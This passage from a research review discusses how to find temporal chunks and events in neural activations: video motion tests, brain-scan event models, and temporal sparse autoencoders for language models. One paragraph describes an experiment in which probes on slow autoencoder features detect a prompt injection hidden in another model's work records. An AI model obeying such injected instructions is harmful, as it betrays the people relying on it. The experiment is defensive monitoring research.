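Comparing values the same number of steps apart isn't enough if the boundaries were chosen using those same values. With the three blocks from the clustering, values one step apart differ by 0.70 within a block and 0.90 across a boundary, and values two steps apart differ by 1.02 within a block and 1.55 across a boundary. The clustering put its boundaries where the series happened to change most, so the differences across them were bound to be larger.

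Brain researchers face the same problem because scans change slowly. According to *BrainIAK*, a paper on scan-analysis software, a widely used model for finding events assumes that a brain region is always in some discrete event state. *Emotions in the Brain Are Dynamic and Contextually Dependent* adds that at each moment the model can only stay in its current state or advance to the next, and must visit every state. A researcher who asks for ten events will get ten unbroken blocks, whatever the signal. *Repeated Viewing of a Narrative Movie Changes Event Timescales in The Brain* therefore finds the boundaries in half of the participants and tests them on the other half, using only pairs of moments five scans apart.

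Testing on other people rules out boundaries that fit noise in one group's scans, but not boundaries caused by a slow change in the film, such as fading light, because both groups saw it. The same applies to two networks that process the same clip. A useful null model is a set of random signals, smoothed until they change as slowly as the real one, then divided and scored in the same way. Sarkar and Howard's similarity plots need this comparison because layers with a long memory would change slowly even if they hadn't divided the sequence into units.

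### Information that comes from the cut

The way a researcher divides the data can also produce the result. Suppose someone splits a network's activations at the boundaries people marked in the coffee film and finds that the segments predict how long the grinding lasted. The activations may have added nothing to that prediction, because the boundaries alone give the duration.

*Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (Bae and Cha, 2026) measured this effect in brain recordings from mice doing a visual task. Their system cuts each trial when the stimulus appears and when the mouse first moves, then summarizes the neural activity in each part. A probe uses these summaries to predict whether the mouse moved within two seconds of the stimulus and how quickly it reacted. Bae and Cha also trained a probe on the time of the first movement alone. The movement scores below are correlations between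 predictions and labels, and the reaction-time scores are the share of variance explained. A score of zero on either measure means no information.

| Where the second cut falls | Movement, with neural data | Movement, timing alone | Reaction time, with neural data | Reaction time, timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the true movement | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| At another trial's movement | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
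| At a fixed midpoint | 0.22 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

With the true cuts, timing alone predicts both quantities better than the summaries of neural activity. About a third of the movement score remains when the cuts carry no information about the mouse's behaviour, and that part must come from the neurons. Bae and Cha have stronger evidence from monkeys reaching in different directions. The summaries scored 0.23 for reach direction and timing only 0.01, so the cuts can't explain the result.

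### The coupling problem

A probe may not be reading a feature that spans time, even if it is selective and its cuts are well placed. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probes V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for physical quantities. Both networks learned from videos with parts hidden, VideoMAE-v2 by reconstructing the missing pixels and V-JEPA 2 by predicting the vectors that represent the hidden parts.

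In one experiment, the probes had to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones in which, for example, an object vanished or a cube turned into a cone. The two videos in each pair differed only at a single breakpoint, so texture and colour were little help. For V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

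In another experiment, a ball moved in a straight line. Probes could read its speed and the size of its acceleration from the early layers, but could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues found that direction was spread over dozens of dimensions in a circular arrangement, and that changing it required coordinated changes to many of them. A network can therefore represent a motion without storing it in one variable.

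Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) point out in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* that a probe could recover motion from features that represent only positions. If a ball rolls left, for example, a network could have a feature for each position the ball passes through and none for leftward motion, and the probe could still detect the motion by combining the position features. They call this the coupling problem, because an object can't move without changing how the frames look.

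In the ball experiment, the objection applies more to speed than to direction. Joseph and colleagues' linear probes used activations averaged over the whole clip. A fast ball covers more ground than a slow one, and that difference would remain after averaging. But balls rolling left and right along the same path pass through the same places, so position features could reveal direction only if they also reflected time, as a feature for "ball on the left at the start of the clip" would.

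### A ball that can be anywhere at any time

Li and colleagues' test uses clips in which position and motion are unrelated on average. They rendered 3,000 clips of 16 frames each, in which the only change is a white ball moving over a plain grey background. The ball's starting position is random and independent of its motion. It can start well beyond the edges of the screen, so at every time step it is equally likely to be at any point on the screen. In some clips it enters or leaves the screen, and in others it never appears.

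At each time step, the researchers take the activation of a feature in the patch of the frame that contains the ball, or zero if the ball is off the screen. They then compare these activations with a motion quantity, such as speed:

covariance = average over the clip of [activation × (speed − average speed)]

In a simple example, a screen has three places, numbered 1 to 3, and a ball has speeds of 0, 1 and 2 at three time steps, so it moves forward one place and then two. One feature depends only on position and has activations of 0, 6 and 3 at places 1, 2 and 3. Another equals the ball's speed whenever the ball is on the screen.

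| Places visited | Position feature | Covariance with speed | Speed feature | Covariance with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
| −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 6 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0, 6, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 6, 3, 0 | −2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 3, 0, 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | | 0.33 |

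The position feature covaries with speed in individual clips, but its average across clips is exactly zero. If the ball had always started on the screen, as it does in the last three clips, the position feature would average −1 and the speed feature 0, and the test would have wrongly flagged the position feature.

Li and colleagues prove in four steps that this works for every feature that depends only on position:

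1. Within a clip, the differences between the speed and its average add up to zero. Subtracting the feature's own average activation therefore changes nothing, and the covariance reduces to the formula above.
2. Keep the ball's motion fixed and average over all starting positions. The speeds are the same in every clip, so only the activations need averaging.
3. The average activation is the same at every time step, because the ball is equally likely to be at each point on the screen and the feature counts as zero elsewhere. In the example it is 1.5 at all three steps.
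4. The expected covariance is therefore this constant multiplied by the average difference from the average speed, which is zero.

The result holds for each possible motion, so it also holds for a mixture of motions. It doesn't hold for correlation, which rescales each clip by how much the activation varies within it. For example, Li and colleagues construct a position feature whose covariance averages zero but whose correlation averages −1/3.

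With a finite number of clips, the average covariance will rarely be exactly zero. The test therefore flags a feature only if its average differs significantly from zero, with a threshold adjusted for the number of features tested. The guarantee in the test's name is statistical, because chance alone could still produce a false flag in up to 5 percent of runs for each motion quantity.

### What the test flags

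Li and colleagues tested the final layers of several video networks for five quantities: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and direction. They first treated each number in the activation vector as a feature, then tested features from sparse autoencoders trained on each network's activations. DINOv2, which processes each image separately, was the control.

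| Network | Axes flagged | Autoencoder features flagged | Autoencoder features with a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on actions | 707 of 768 (92.1%) | 109 of 6,144 (1.8%) | 637 |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 (70.3%) | 172 of 6,144 (2.8%) | 571 |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 (55.5%) | 13 of 6,144 (0.2%) | 93 |
| V-JEPA2 | 294 of 1,024 (28.7%) | 62 of 8,192 (0.8%) | 2,783 |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 0 of 6,144 | 597 |

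The share of axes shows how widely motion information is spread, but it is a poor measure of how much of each axis that information takes up. In a check on artificial activations with known contents, the test flagged every direction with as little as 0.004 percent of its squared length devoted to motion, and none of 200 directions without motion. An axis in VideoMAE could therefore carry mostly colour or shape and still count among the 92.1 percent.

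The shares for the autoencoders are small partly because the autoencoders learned from films of hands and objects, and most of their features never responded to the white ball in the clips. Among the features that gave a usable result, the test flagged 17 percent in fine-tuned VideoMAE and 2 percent in V-JEPA2.

In V-JEPA2, the share of flagged axes was 51.3 percent in an early layer, 83.6 percent in a middle layer and 28.7 percent in the last. This agrees with Joseph and colleagues' finding that physical information weakens towards the output. However, the test flagged no axis for direction in the last layer. One possible reason is that direction is an angle, which jumps from 180 to −180 degrees as a ball turns. Covariance with the angle could easily miss the circular arrangement that Joseph and colleagues describe.

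The test also doesn't show which kind of motion a flagged axis represents. In all the video networks except fine-tuned VideoMAE, it flagged far more axes for acceleration than for anything else, but Li and colleagues don't conclude that these axes represent acceleration. They prove that no set of clips can separate velocity from every other motion quantity a network might use, and they give an example where the direction that covaries most with velocity is perpendicular to the one that encodes it.

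The test could also flag a feature that tracks how late in the clip a frame comes, if the ball's average speed changed as the clips went on. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only features that depend solely on the ball's position. DINOv2's zero doesn't rule it out either, because DINOv2 received each frame without its place in the order. Pairing each clip's activations with the motion from a different clip would help distinguish timing features from motion features, because timing features would keep their covariance with motion while motion features would lose most of theirs.

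### Removing the flagged features

If these features help a network recognise actions, removing them should lower its accuracy more than removing other features. Li and colleagues tested this on Something-Something v2, a set of short videos showing 174 kinds of action, such as pushing an object from left to right. They erased the part of the network's activations that lay along the directions of the flagged autoencoder features. For comparison, they did the same with three equally large sets of features: those most weakly related to the ball's motion, those with an intermediate relation to it, and a random sample of the unflagged features. The table gives accuracy on 1,740 videos.

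| Network | Features erased | Nothing erased | Flagged | Intermediate | Weakest relation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 59.5% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA2 | 62 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 55.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Only fine-tuned VideoMAE lost most from erasing the flagged features. In V-JEPA2, erasing them did the least harm of the four.

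Li and colleagues suggest that the test may have missed important motion features, especially ones that respond to hands but not to a ball, or that the autoencoders may have divided the activations badly. They think a more likely explanation is that the networks contain motion features but classify actions largely without them. The part of the network that names the action could combine "object here in this frame" with "object further left in the next", which is the coupling problem again. Networks built on DINOv2 classify actions in the same films respectably this way, even though DINOv2 has no features that span frames.

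Another weakness of the comparison is that erasing equal numbers of features doesn't necessarily remove equal amounts of activity. Erasing features that are very active on these films could do more damage, whatever they represent. Matching the groups by how much activity is removed would make the result easier to interpret.

Two further tests also gave mixed results. The networks had to tell apart the actions in 35 pairs that differ mainly in their motion, such as turning the camera up or down. Erasing flagged features lowered fine-tuned VideoMAE's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for random features. For V-JEPA2, the drop was 1.7 points, slightly less than the 2.2 for random features.

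The researchers then set single features to values far above or below their usual range. One flagged feature in VideoMAE switched the answer between "continues spinning" and "quickly stops" in two thirds of the videos. Across 20 pairs of actions, a flagged feature switched at least half of the answers in six cases for VideoMAE, five for V-JEPA2 and three for TimeSformer. Features with a weak relation to motion did so in no cases for VideoMAE and in four for each of the other models. The evidence that flagged features control the output is therefore best for fine-tuned VideoMAE and weak for the other two. Even in VideoMAE, each switch changes one answer about a clip that has already ended.

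### Features that flicker

Sparse autoencoders also make lasting features harder to find. Many keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each patch and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and three have strengths of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0 in one frame and 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1 in the next. The strengths have barely changed, but the second feature has switched off and the third has switched on.

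Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the correlation between each feature's activation in one frame and its activation in the next. The average was 0.435 in DINOv2's own activations and 0.277 after a standard autoencoder. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. Someone who treated each active period as a chunk would find boundaries that the autoencoder had created. Li and colleagues avoided this kind of autoencoder for that reason.

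Smoothing the features afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In Dokme and Vishwanath's experiments, it barely raised the correlation, and a linear probe's accuracy at recognising actions fell from 19.1 to about 7 percent. They had more success training autoencoders to give the same patch similar features in consecutive frames and to give different patches different features. One version also puts the most important information in a fifth of the dictionary. That version reached a correlation of 0.462 and kept the probe's accuracy at 20.0 percent, but it reconstructed the original activations less well, explaining 28 percent of their variance instead of 45.

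Features trained this way are easier to follow through a film, but their persistence is poor evidence for chunks. Their correlation of 0.462 is higher than DINOv2's 0.435, so some of the stability must come from the autoencoder's training. DINOv2 never compares two frames, so its own correlation measures how slowly the pictures change.

Dokme and Vishwanath also zeroed the ten features that mattered most to a probe. With one of the new autoencoders, the probe's accuracy fell from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random features had no such effect. This shows that the probe relied on a few identifiable features. The test didn't involve DINOv2 itself, so it doesn't show that DINOv2 uses those features.

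### From motion to events

None of these tests involves detecting events. The ball clips contain 16 frames and a single moving object, and each patch in VideoMAE and V-JEPA2 covers two consecutive frames. A feature that compares those two frames could pass the No-False-Positives test without retaining information beyond them. Grinding coffee involves many movements and some pauses, and a chunk for grinding would have to last through all of them.

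Li and colleagues' proof extends in principle to other problems, if they have a misleading property that researchers can randomize independently of the one they are looking for, and that has the same distribution at every time step. For the coffee film, the misleading property would be the appearance of each frame, and the property of interest would be the activity under way. Each view of the hand, the grinder and the mug would have to be as likely at one stage as at any other, which can't be true of real films of coffee making.

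Films with several objects are harder still. Li and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when the objects' positions depend on one another, as with a hand and the grinder it is turning, because a feature for "these two things are close together" may correlate with the motion without representing it. Animated films could avoid some of these difficulties. If the hand stopped for a few seconds in the middle of the grinding, a motion feature should become inactive, but a feature for the whole event should stay active. If the same circular movement then appeared while the person was cleaning the grinder, the event feature should stay inactive.

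## Can chunks be read from a language model's activations?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each one. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in these vectors, but the usual training objective doesn't favour a feature that stays active for a whole event over one that switches on and off from token to token.

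### An objective that ignores order

A sparse autoencoder gives each token a code, *z*, which lists how strongly each direction in its dictionary, *D*, contributes. Training minimizes

cost = average over tokens of [‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λR*(*z*)]

where *x* is the token's activation vector. The first term measures how badly the code reconstructs the activations. The second penalizes codes that use many features, and *R* is typically the sum of the features' strengths.

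Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this cost assumes about time. Minimizing it amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior with one separate factor for each token:

*P*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ) ∝ e^(−*λR*(*z*₁)) × … × e^(−*λR*(*z*ₜ))

Such a prior treats the features at one token as independent of those at the next. For example, a feature with strengths 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 over six tokens gets a penalty of 3*λ*, and so does one with strengths 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Shuffling the tokens leaves the penalty unchanged, and researchers often shuffle them for training. Under the prior, the expected number of active features is also about the same at every position, although later tokens have more preceding context.

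The codes can still violate this assumption. Each activation vector already reflects the earlier text, so a feature can stay active for a long stretch if the activations support it, but the objective doesn't reward this persistence.

### How much of a token comes from its context

Lubana and colleagues checked the assumption against the activations of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model and of Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated how many directions the activations use at each position by comparing activations from many texts at that position. For instance, if the squared cosine between two activation vectors averages 0.05, the estimate is 1/0.05, or 20 directions. The estimate rose steadily through the text but stayed almost constant when they shuffled the positions within each text, so a fixed number of features fits long texts badly.

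They also measured how much of a token's activation vector can be built by adding up multiples of the vectors of earlier tokens. With 500 tokens of context, the earlier vectors accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance.

This is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't mean that the past predicts 80 percent of the next activation, because the calculation uses the current vector to choose the best combination of earlier ones. With so many vectors to combine, even unrelated ones would account for part of the current vector. Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 numbers each, so 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22 percent of a vector pointing in a random direction.

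In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how strongly later activations still pointed in a single feature's direction after that feature became active. In ordinary documents, this signal faded roughly in proportion to the distance raised to the power −0.32. When they joined sentences from different documents, the power was about −0.9. On those curves, 23 percent of the signal at the next token remains after 100 tokens of ordinary text, but less than 2 percent remains in the mixed text. Features therefore persist partly because the document stays on its subject.

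However, a standard autoencoder loses little accuracy by ignoring this persistence. Luo and colleagues added each feature's activity at the previous token to the reconstruction, with a fitted weight for each feature. This removed less than 1 percent of the remaining error in both models they tested. Standard autoencoders reconstruct the contextual information well enough, but they may spread it over features that don't stay active for long.

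### Separating the predictable part from the new part

Lubana and colleagues propose a different way to divide the activations, called Temporal Feature Analysis. It works as follows:

1. An encoder gives each token a preliminary code.
2. An attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier codes. This average is the predicted part.
3. The method subtracts the predicted part from the activations.
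4. A sparse autoencoder encodes what remains, using only a few features. This is the new part.
5. The two parts together reconstruct the activations, and training reduces the error.

The sparsity limit applies only to the new part. Suppose a code has two entries, one for "grinding" and one for "noun". Three earlier tokens have the codes (0.9, 0), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2), and attention gives them weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted part is then (0.74, 0.18). If the current token's code is (0.80, 0.90), the new part is (0.06, 0.72). An autoencoder that keeps one feature would encode only "noun", because the context already predicts most of the "grinding" entry.

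Calling the first part "predicted" is a slight overstatement, because the current token helps choose the attention weights. The method is closer to finding earlier tokens that resemble the current one than to forecasting it.

On a set of simple stories, the predicted and new parts together explained 73 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, about the same as the best standard autoencoder. The predicted part made up about three quarters of the reconstruction by size but explained only 11 percent of the variance alone, while the new part explained 64 percent. Much of the predicted part must therefore be a large component that hardly changes. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on half as many tokens, it explained 62 percent of the variance in activations on general text, compared with 73 percent for a standard autoencoder.

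### Fifty stories with clear events

To test whether the predicted part follows events, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with sudden changes of event and label the events. Most of the stories were under 150 tokens. The researchers computed codes for every token and subtracted the average code to remove anything shared by the whole story. They then compared the cosine similarity of token pairs from the same event with that of pairs from different events.

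Similarity was much higher within events than across them for the predicted part, but generally low for the new part and the standard autoencoders. Lubana and colleagues also clustered the codes of separate, simpler stories. The clusters from standard autoencoders tended to group occurrences of the same word, such as every "and", while those from the predicted part seemed to match stretches of the story.

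A related test shows what kind of information each code contains. The researchers split each story's activations into slowly and quickly changing components with about equal energy. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each component with the pattern in each code. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
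|---|---|---|
| Predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard autoencoders (three kinds) | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Temporal Feature Analysis separates slow information from fast information much more cleanly than standard autoencoders do. It is harder to show that the slow information is about events, because the method would produce a slow signal even from a text without events. Each predicted code is an average of earlier codes, and the averages for neighbouring tokens overlap, as they did for the digits of pi.

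The distance between tokens matters here too. In a story of 120 tokens with four equal events, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, and two from different events are about 50 apart. A code that drifts steadily, with a similarity of 0.95 between neighbouring tokens that falls by 5 percent with each further token, would have an average similarity of 0.62 within the labelled events and 0.15 across them, even though the code itself has no events.

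Lubana and colleagues' comparison with standard autoencoders doesn't solve this problem. It uses the same pairs of tokens and shows that distance alone doesn't create a gap in every code. But standard codes change quickly, so even nearby tokens have little similarity that distance could reduce. Subtracting the average code doesn't solve the problem either, because a drifting code still drifts afterwards. The description of the test doesn't mention matching pairs by distance.

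For the raw activations, Lubana and colleagues built a comparison signal in the same paper by replacing each pair's similarity with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. Applying this method to the predicted part could help solve the problem, because it would keep the effect of distance and remove any sudden change at a particular place. In the drifting example, the comparison signal would reproduce the 0.62 and 0.15 exactly. A code that followed events would show a larger gap than the comparison signal.

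Some evidence suggests that the predicted part does more than drift. The attention layer's weights formed blocks instead of spreading evenly over the past, and the researchers relate these blocks to parts of events. Adding noise to the activations also merged small blocks into larger ones, as might happen if short events were nested in longer ones. These judgements come from plots of a few texts, though, and noise might also make a drifting signal look coarser.

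No person marked the boundaries independently. The researchers checked GPT-5's labels and found that they matched their own sense of the events, a reasonable check for stories written to have obvious breaks. But the words usually change when the event changes suddenly, so the test can't distinguish a representation of the event from a representation of its vocabulary. A story could avoid this problem by describing two events in similar words, such as grinding beans for a guest and then cleaning the grinder.

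One experiment tested whether the predicted part affects the model's output. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma-2-2B a random walk of up to 500 words between neighbouring squares. The model learned to predict a neighbouring word. The researchers then replaced the final token's representation with one for another square, using either the predicted part or the new part. With the predicted part, the model's next word changed to suit the substituted square for four of the nine squares. The new part also worked for two of those four. This shows that the predicted part has some control over the next word in a task about position on a grid.

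### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an ordinary autoencoder and add a reward for consistency. They reserve 20 percent of the features for high-level information and train them to reconstruct the activations as well as they can alone. The other 80 percent supply the detail. An extra term in the cost then encourages the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens to agree:

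extra cost = −ln [e^(*s* with own neighbour) / sum of e^(*s* with every neighbour in the batch)]

where *s* is the cosine similarity between two codes. The batch contains pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts, so a token's code should resemble the one before it more than it resembles codes from elsewhere. The full version makes the same comparison in both directions.

The comparison with other texts prevents the trivial solution of giving every token the same code. Neighbours would then agree perfectly, but in a batch of three pairs the extra loss would be ln 3, or 1.10. If a code has a similarity of 0.9 with its own neighbour and 0.1 with the other two, this loss is only 0.64.

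The high-level features did become steadier. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump each feature made between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for the rest. In a similar autoencoder without the extra term, it was 0.15 for the general features and 0.12 for the rest.

In another demonstration, they joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features changed clearly at the joins. Nobody has to judge where the boundaries are in a text like this, which is an advantage over the GPT-5 stories. But subject, style and vocabulary all change at once, so the result shows only that the features can follow large changes of topic.

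Some features stayed active after a join, in text unrelated to them. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains the earlier context and the autoencoder reveals it. That may be right, but the extra training term could also cause the overlap, because it encourages agreement between every pair of neighbouring tokens, including the pair on either side of a join. Examining the same features in an autoencoder trained without the extra term would help to decide between these explanations.

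The designer's choice of which tokens to compare also affects what persists. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so instead of its neighbour, a probe became 11 percentage points better at identifying which exam question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. The length of the units therefore partly reflects a training choice, much as the preferred segment length did in CompILE.

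The high-level features were also useful for steering, where a researcher strengthens a feature while the model writes. Across 30 features, steering changed the meaning of the output and kept it more coherent than steering with features from other autoencoders, which often made the model repeat words. This is evidence that the high-level features can influence many tokens. But the researcher decides how long to apply the feature, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would start or end a unit by itself.

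### A timescale for each feature

Temporal Feature Analysis and Temporal Sparse Autoencoders both decide beforehand which part of the code should be slow. Luo and colleagues let each feature learn how long to last. Every feature has a state that carries over from token to token:

state = *λ* × previous state + (1 − *λ*) × current activation

This *λ* is unrelated to the one in the sparsity penalty. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations from the states, so training raises a feature's *λ* if the feature's past activity helps reconstruct the activations at later tokens. When *λ* is 0.9, a state loses half its strength in about seven tokens.

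After training, most features decay quickly. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the median *λ* was about 0.13, so little of a typical feature's activation carries over to the next token. Five slow features that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B have *λ* between 0.77 and 0.92, which corresponds to half-lives of about three to eight tokens. An event described over several sentences spans many more tokens, so these features can cover it only if the text keeps reactivating them.

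A fading state also changes gradually at the boundaries of an event. If a feature with a *λ* of 0.9 has an activation of 1 throughout a 30-token event, its state passes 0.5 at the seventh token and falls below 0.5 at the seventh token after the event ends. A researcher who read the boundaries from the state would have to choose a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would place both boundaries late.

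The slow features were harder to explain from local context. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, read the passages where each feature was most active, wrote a description of the feature, and used it to predict where else the feature would be active. In Gemma-2-2B, these predictions scored 0.79 for the slowest 1 percent of features and 0.89 for the fastest half. In Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. The test partly disadvantages slow features because it predicts their activation at single tokens rather than their accumulated state. Slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, where it is hard to tell the subject from the current token.

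Luo and colleagues also joined four sentences from different academic subjects and compared tokens within and across subjects, much as Lubana and colleagues did with events. Average similarity within subjects and across subjects differed by 0.57 for the slow features' states and by 0.03 for the activations that feed into them. They conclude that accumulation turns weak local signals into information about the whole passage. This may well be right, but they acknowledge that the slow states are smooth partly by construction, which makes the states of nearby tokens similar whatever the tokens are about.

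To help separate the effects, a further experiment averaged a standard autoencoder's codes over time, without retraining its encoder, and trained probes to identify the subject of each token in joined texts. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Codes from Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of features | Subject score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
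| Standard, averaged with *λ* = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard, averaged with a learned *λ* for each feature | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 1 percent consists of the slowest features in the last two rows and random features in the first two. With all the features available, plain averaging identified the subject best but reconstructed the activations badly. A slow code can therefore carry information about a passage without having learned any units. The persistent autoencoder's advantage is that it gathers the subject information into a small set of features and still reconstructs the activations well. This makes the information easier to read, although no single feature in the set marks where a subject starts and ends.

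The slow features can also influence an answer. Luo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B records of another model's work, some containing a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the model reads), and asked whether each record should be flagged. Probes on the slow states still detected the injection up to 350 tokens later, when probes on most other codes had fallen towards chance. Pushing the activations along a direction built from the slow features made "yes" more likely relative to "no", and pushing the opposite way made it less likely. As with single features in video networks, the intervention changes one answer, given after the record has ended.

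### Recurring patterns of activity

Another line of work borrows the word "chunk" from psychology. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* and its expanded version, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (both Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), define a chunk as a recurring pattern of activity in some of a network's neurons. An activation vector belongs to the chunk if those neurons are close enough to their typical values.

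When the researchers know which concept they are looking for, they find its chunk by averaging. Suppose a word occurs three times and three neurons respond as follows.

| Neuron | First | Second | Third | Average | Kept at a tolerance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | no |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | yes |

Neurons 1 and 3 have consistent values across the three occurrences, so they form the chunk, with typical values of 1.0 and −1.0. The largest deviation from these values among the three occurrences is the limit for accepting new cases. Wu and colleagues try 40 tolerances and keep the one that best separates the word from other text in the training data. The result can be checked because it gives a definite prediction of where the concept will occur in new text.

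Without labels, they learn a dictionary of typical vectors, adjusting it to make each activation vector as similar as possible to its closest entry. Like the standard autoencoder's loss, this objective is an average over individual tokens, so the same activation vectors in a different order would give the same dictionary.

By the definition used here, both methods usually find types of individual moments rather than chunks. A pattern that recurs whenever the word "cheese" appears has an identity, but it covers one token and doesn't group that token with its neighbors. A pattern could stay active through a whole event if its concept lasted that long, but neither method searches for a start, an end or an order of steps.

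A third method does find runs of steps. It sorts each neuron's activity into a few levels and writes the whole network's state at each step as a string of level numbers. It then merges strings that often follow one another, and repeats this to build longer units. Wu and colleagues used it on small recurrent networks trained to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared repeatedly, sometimes among random letters. The networks' states showed a recurring pattern for ABCD, and the strings identified the input letters perfectly.

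That perfect match may be weak evidence that the network learned a chunk. If each state simply reflects the letters the network has read, merging frequent neighbours in the letter sequence itself would also produce ABCD. An untrained network might give the same result, because its states also respond to its input. Wu and colleagues have more persuasive evidence from sequences in which the next letter depended on context. There, training created additional chunks in the network's activity, which reflect differences in context that matter for prediction and can't be identified from the current letter alone.

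They also replaced the network's hidden state partway through a sequence. When they gave the network the input B and the state that normally follows A, it predicted C. The corresponding states for B and C worked the same way. This suggests that the hidden state encodes the network's place in the sequence, but if C always follows B in the training data, the input alone could explain the prediction. A stricter test would pair B with a state from a different context, especially a state expected to change the next several letters.

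Wu and colleagues report that changing these recurring states in LLaMA, a larger model, activates or inhibits the associated concepts. This is evidence that the states affect the model's output, but not that they control a whole series of steps.

### Asking for boundaries with a hidden Markov model

Unlike these methods, a hidden Markov model can directly return a list of event boundaries in a story. In 2017, Christopher Baldassano and colleagues developed a version for brain recordings. It is the widely used kind described earlier, which must pass through a fixed number of states in order. Each state has a typical pattern of activity, and fitting the model finds the patterns and the times of change between states that together make the recording most probable.

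Lubana and colleagues cite this work as part of their motivation, but they use similarity and clustering to find events. One could run the same calculation on a language model's activations, with tokens in place of scans. It would assign each token to one state and give each state a start and an end, but the chunks would still be implicit in the language model.

As with brain recordings, researchers would have to check that real activations fall into blocks more sharply than signals that only drift. They could also use some stories to choose the number of events, then test that number on other stories.

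The version for brain recordings also can't identify repeated chunks, because it never returns to an earlier state. If a character grinds coffee in the morning and again at night, the two events get different states even if the activations are identical. A more general hidden Markov model allows states to recur. If one state reappeared whenever a character ground coffee, in new stories and with different wording, it would identify those events as the same chunk, which a boundary alone can't do.

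## Do networks that predict actions hold chunks that control behaviour?

Testing whether a chunk controls behaviour is easier in a network that chooses actions than in one that processes a film or a story, because a researcher can overwrite the supposed chunk and watch what the agent does over its next twenty steps. The most detailed evidence from such tests comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, by Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025). They trained networks to predict the actions of agents with hidden goals, then looked for those goals in the networks' activations and tried to use them to control behaviour.

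### Agents with hidden subgoals

The first of the two environments is a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. An agent moves one square at a time and has to step on colours in a set order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each of the four subgoals (A, B, C and D) is to visit the two colours of one pair in order. Each training task is a sequence of three subgoals, such as A, C, B.

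In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks on a 4 by 4 floor with four colours and one wall. The network has to set the torque at each of its eight joints, so even walking takes many coordinated actions. Each subgoal is a single colour, and each training task has three subgoals.

A shortest-path program produced the recordings for the grid, and a separately trained agent produced those for the ant. The recordings contain observations and actions, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on the grid recordings and a recurrent network on the ant recordings. Both networks learned mainly to predict the next action, which is easier if they can infer where the agent is heading.

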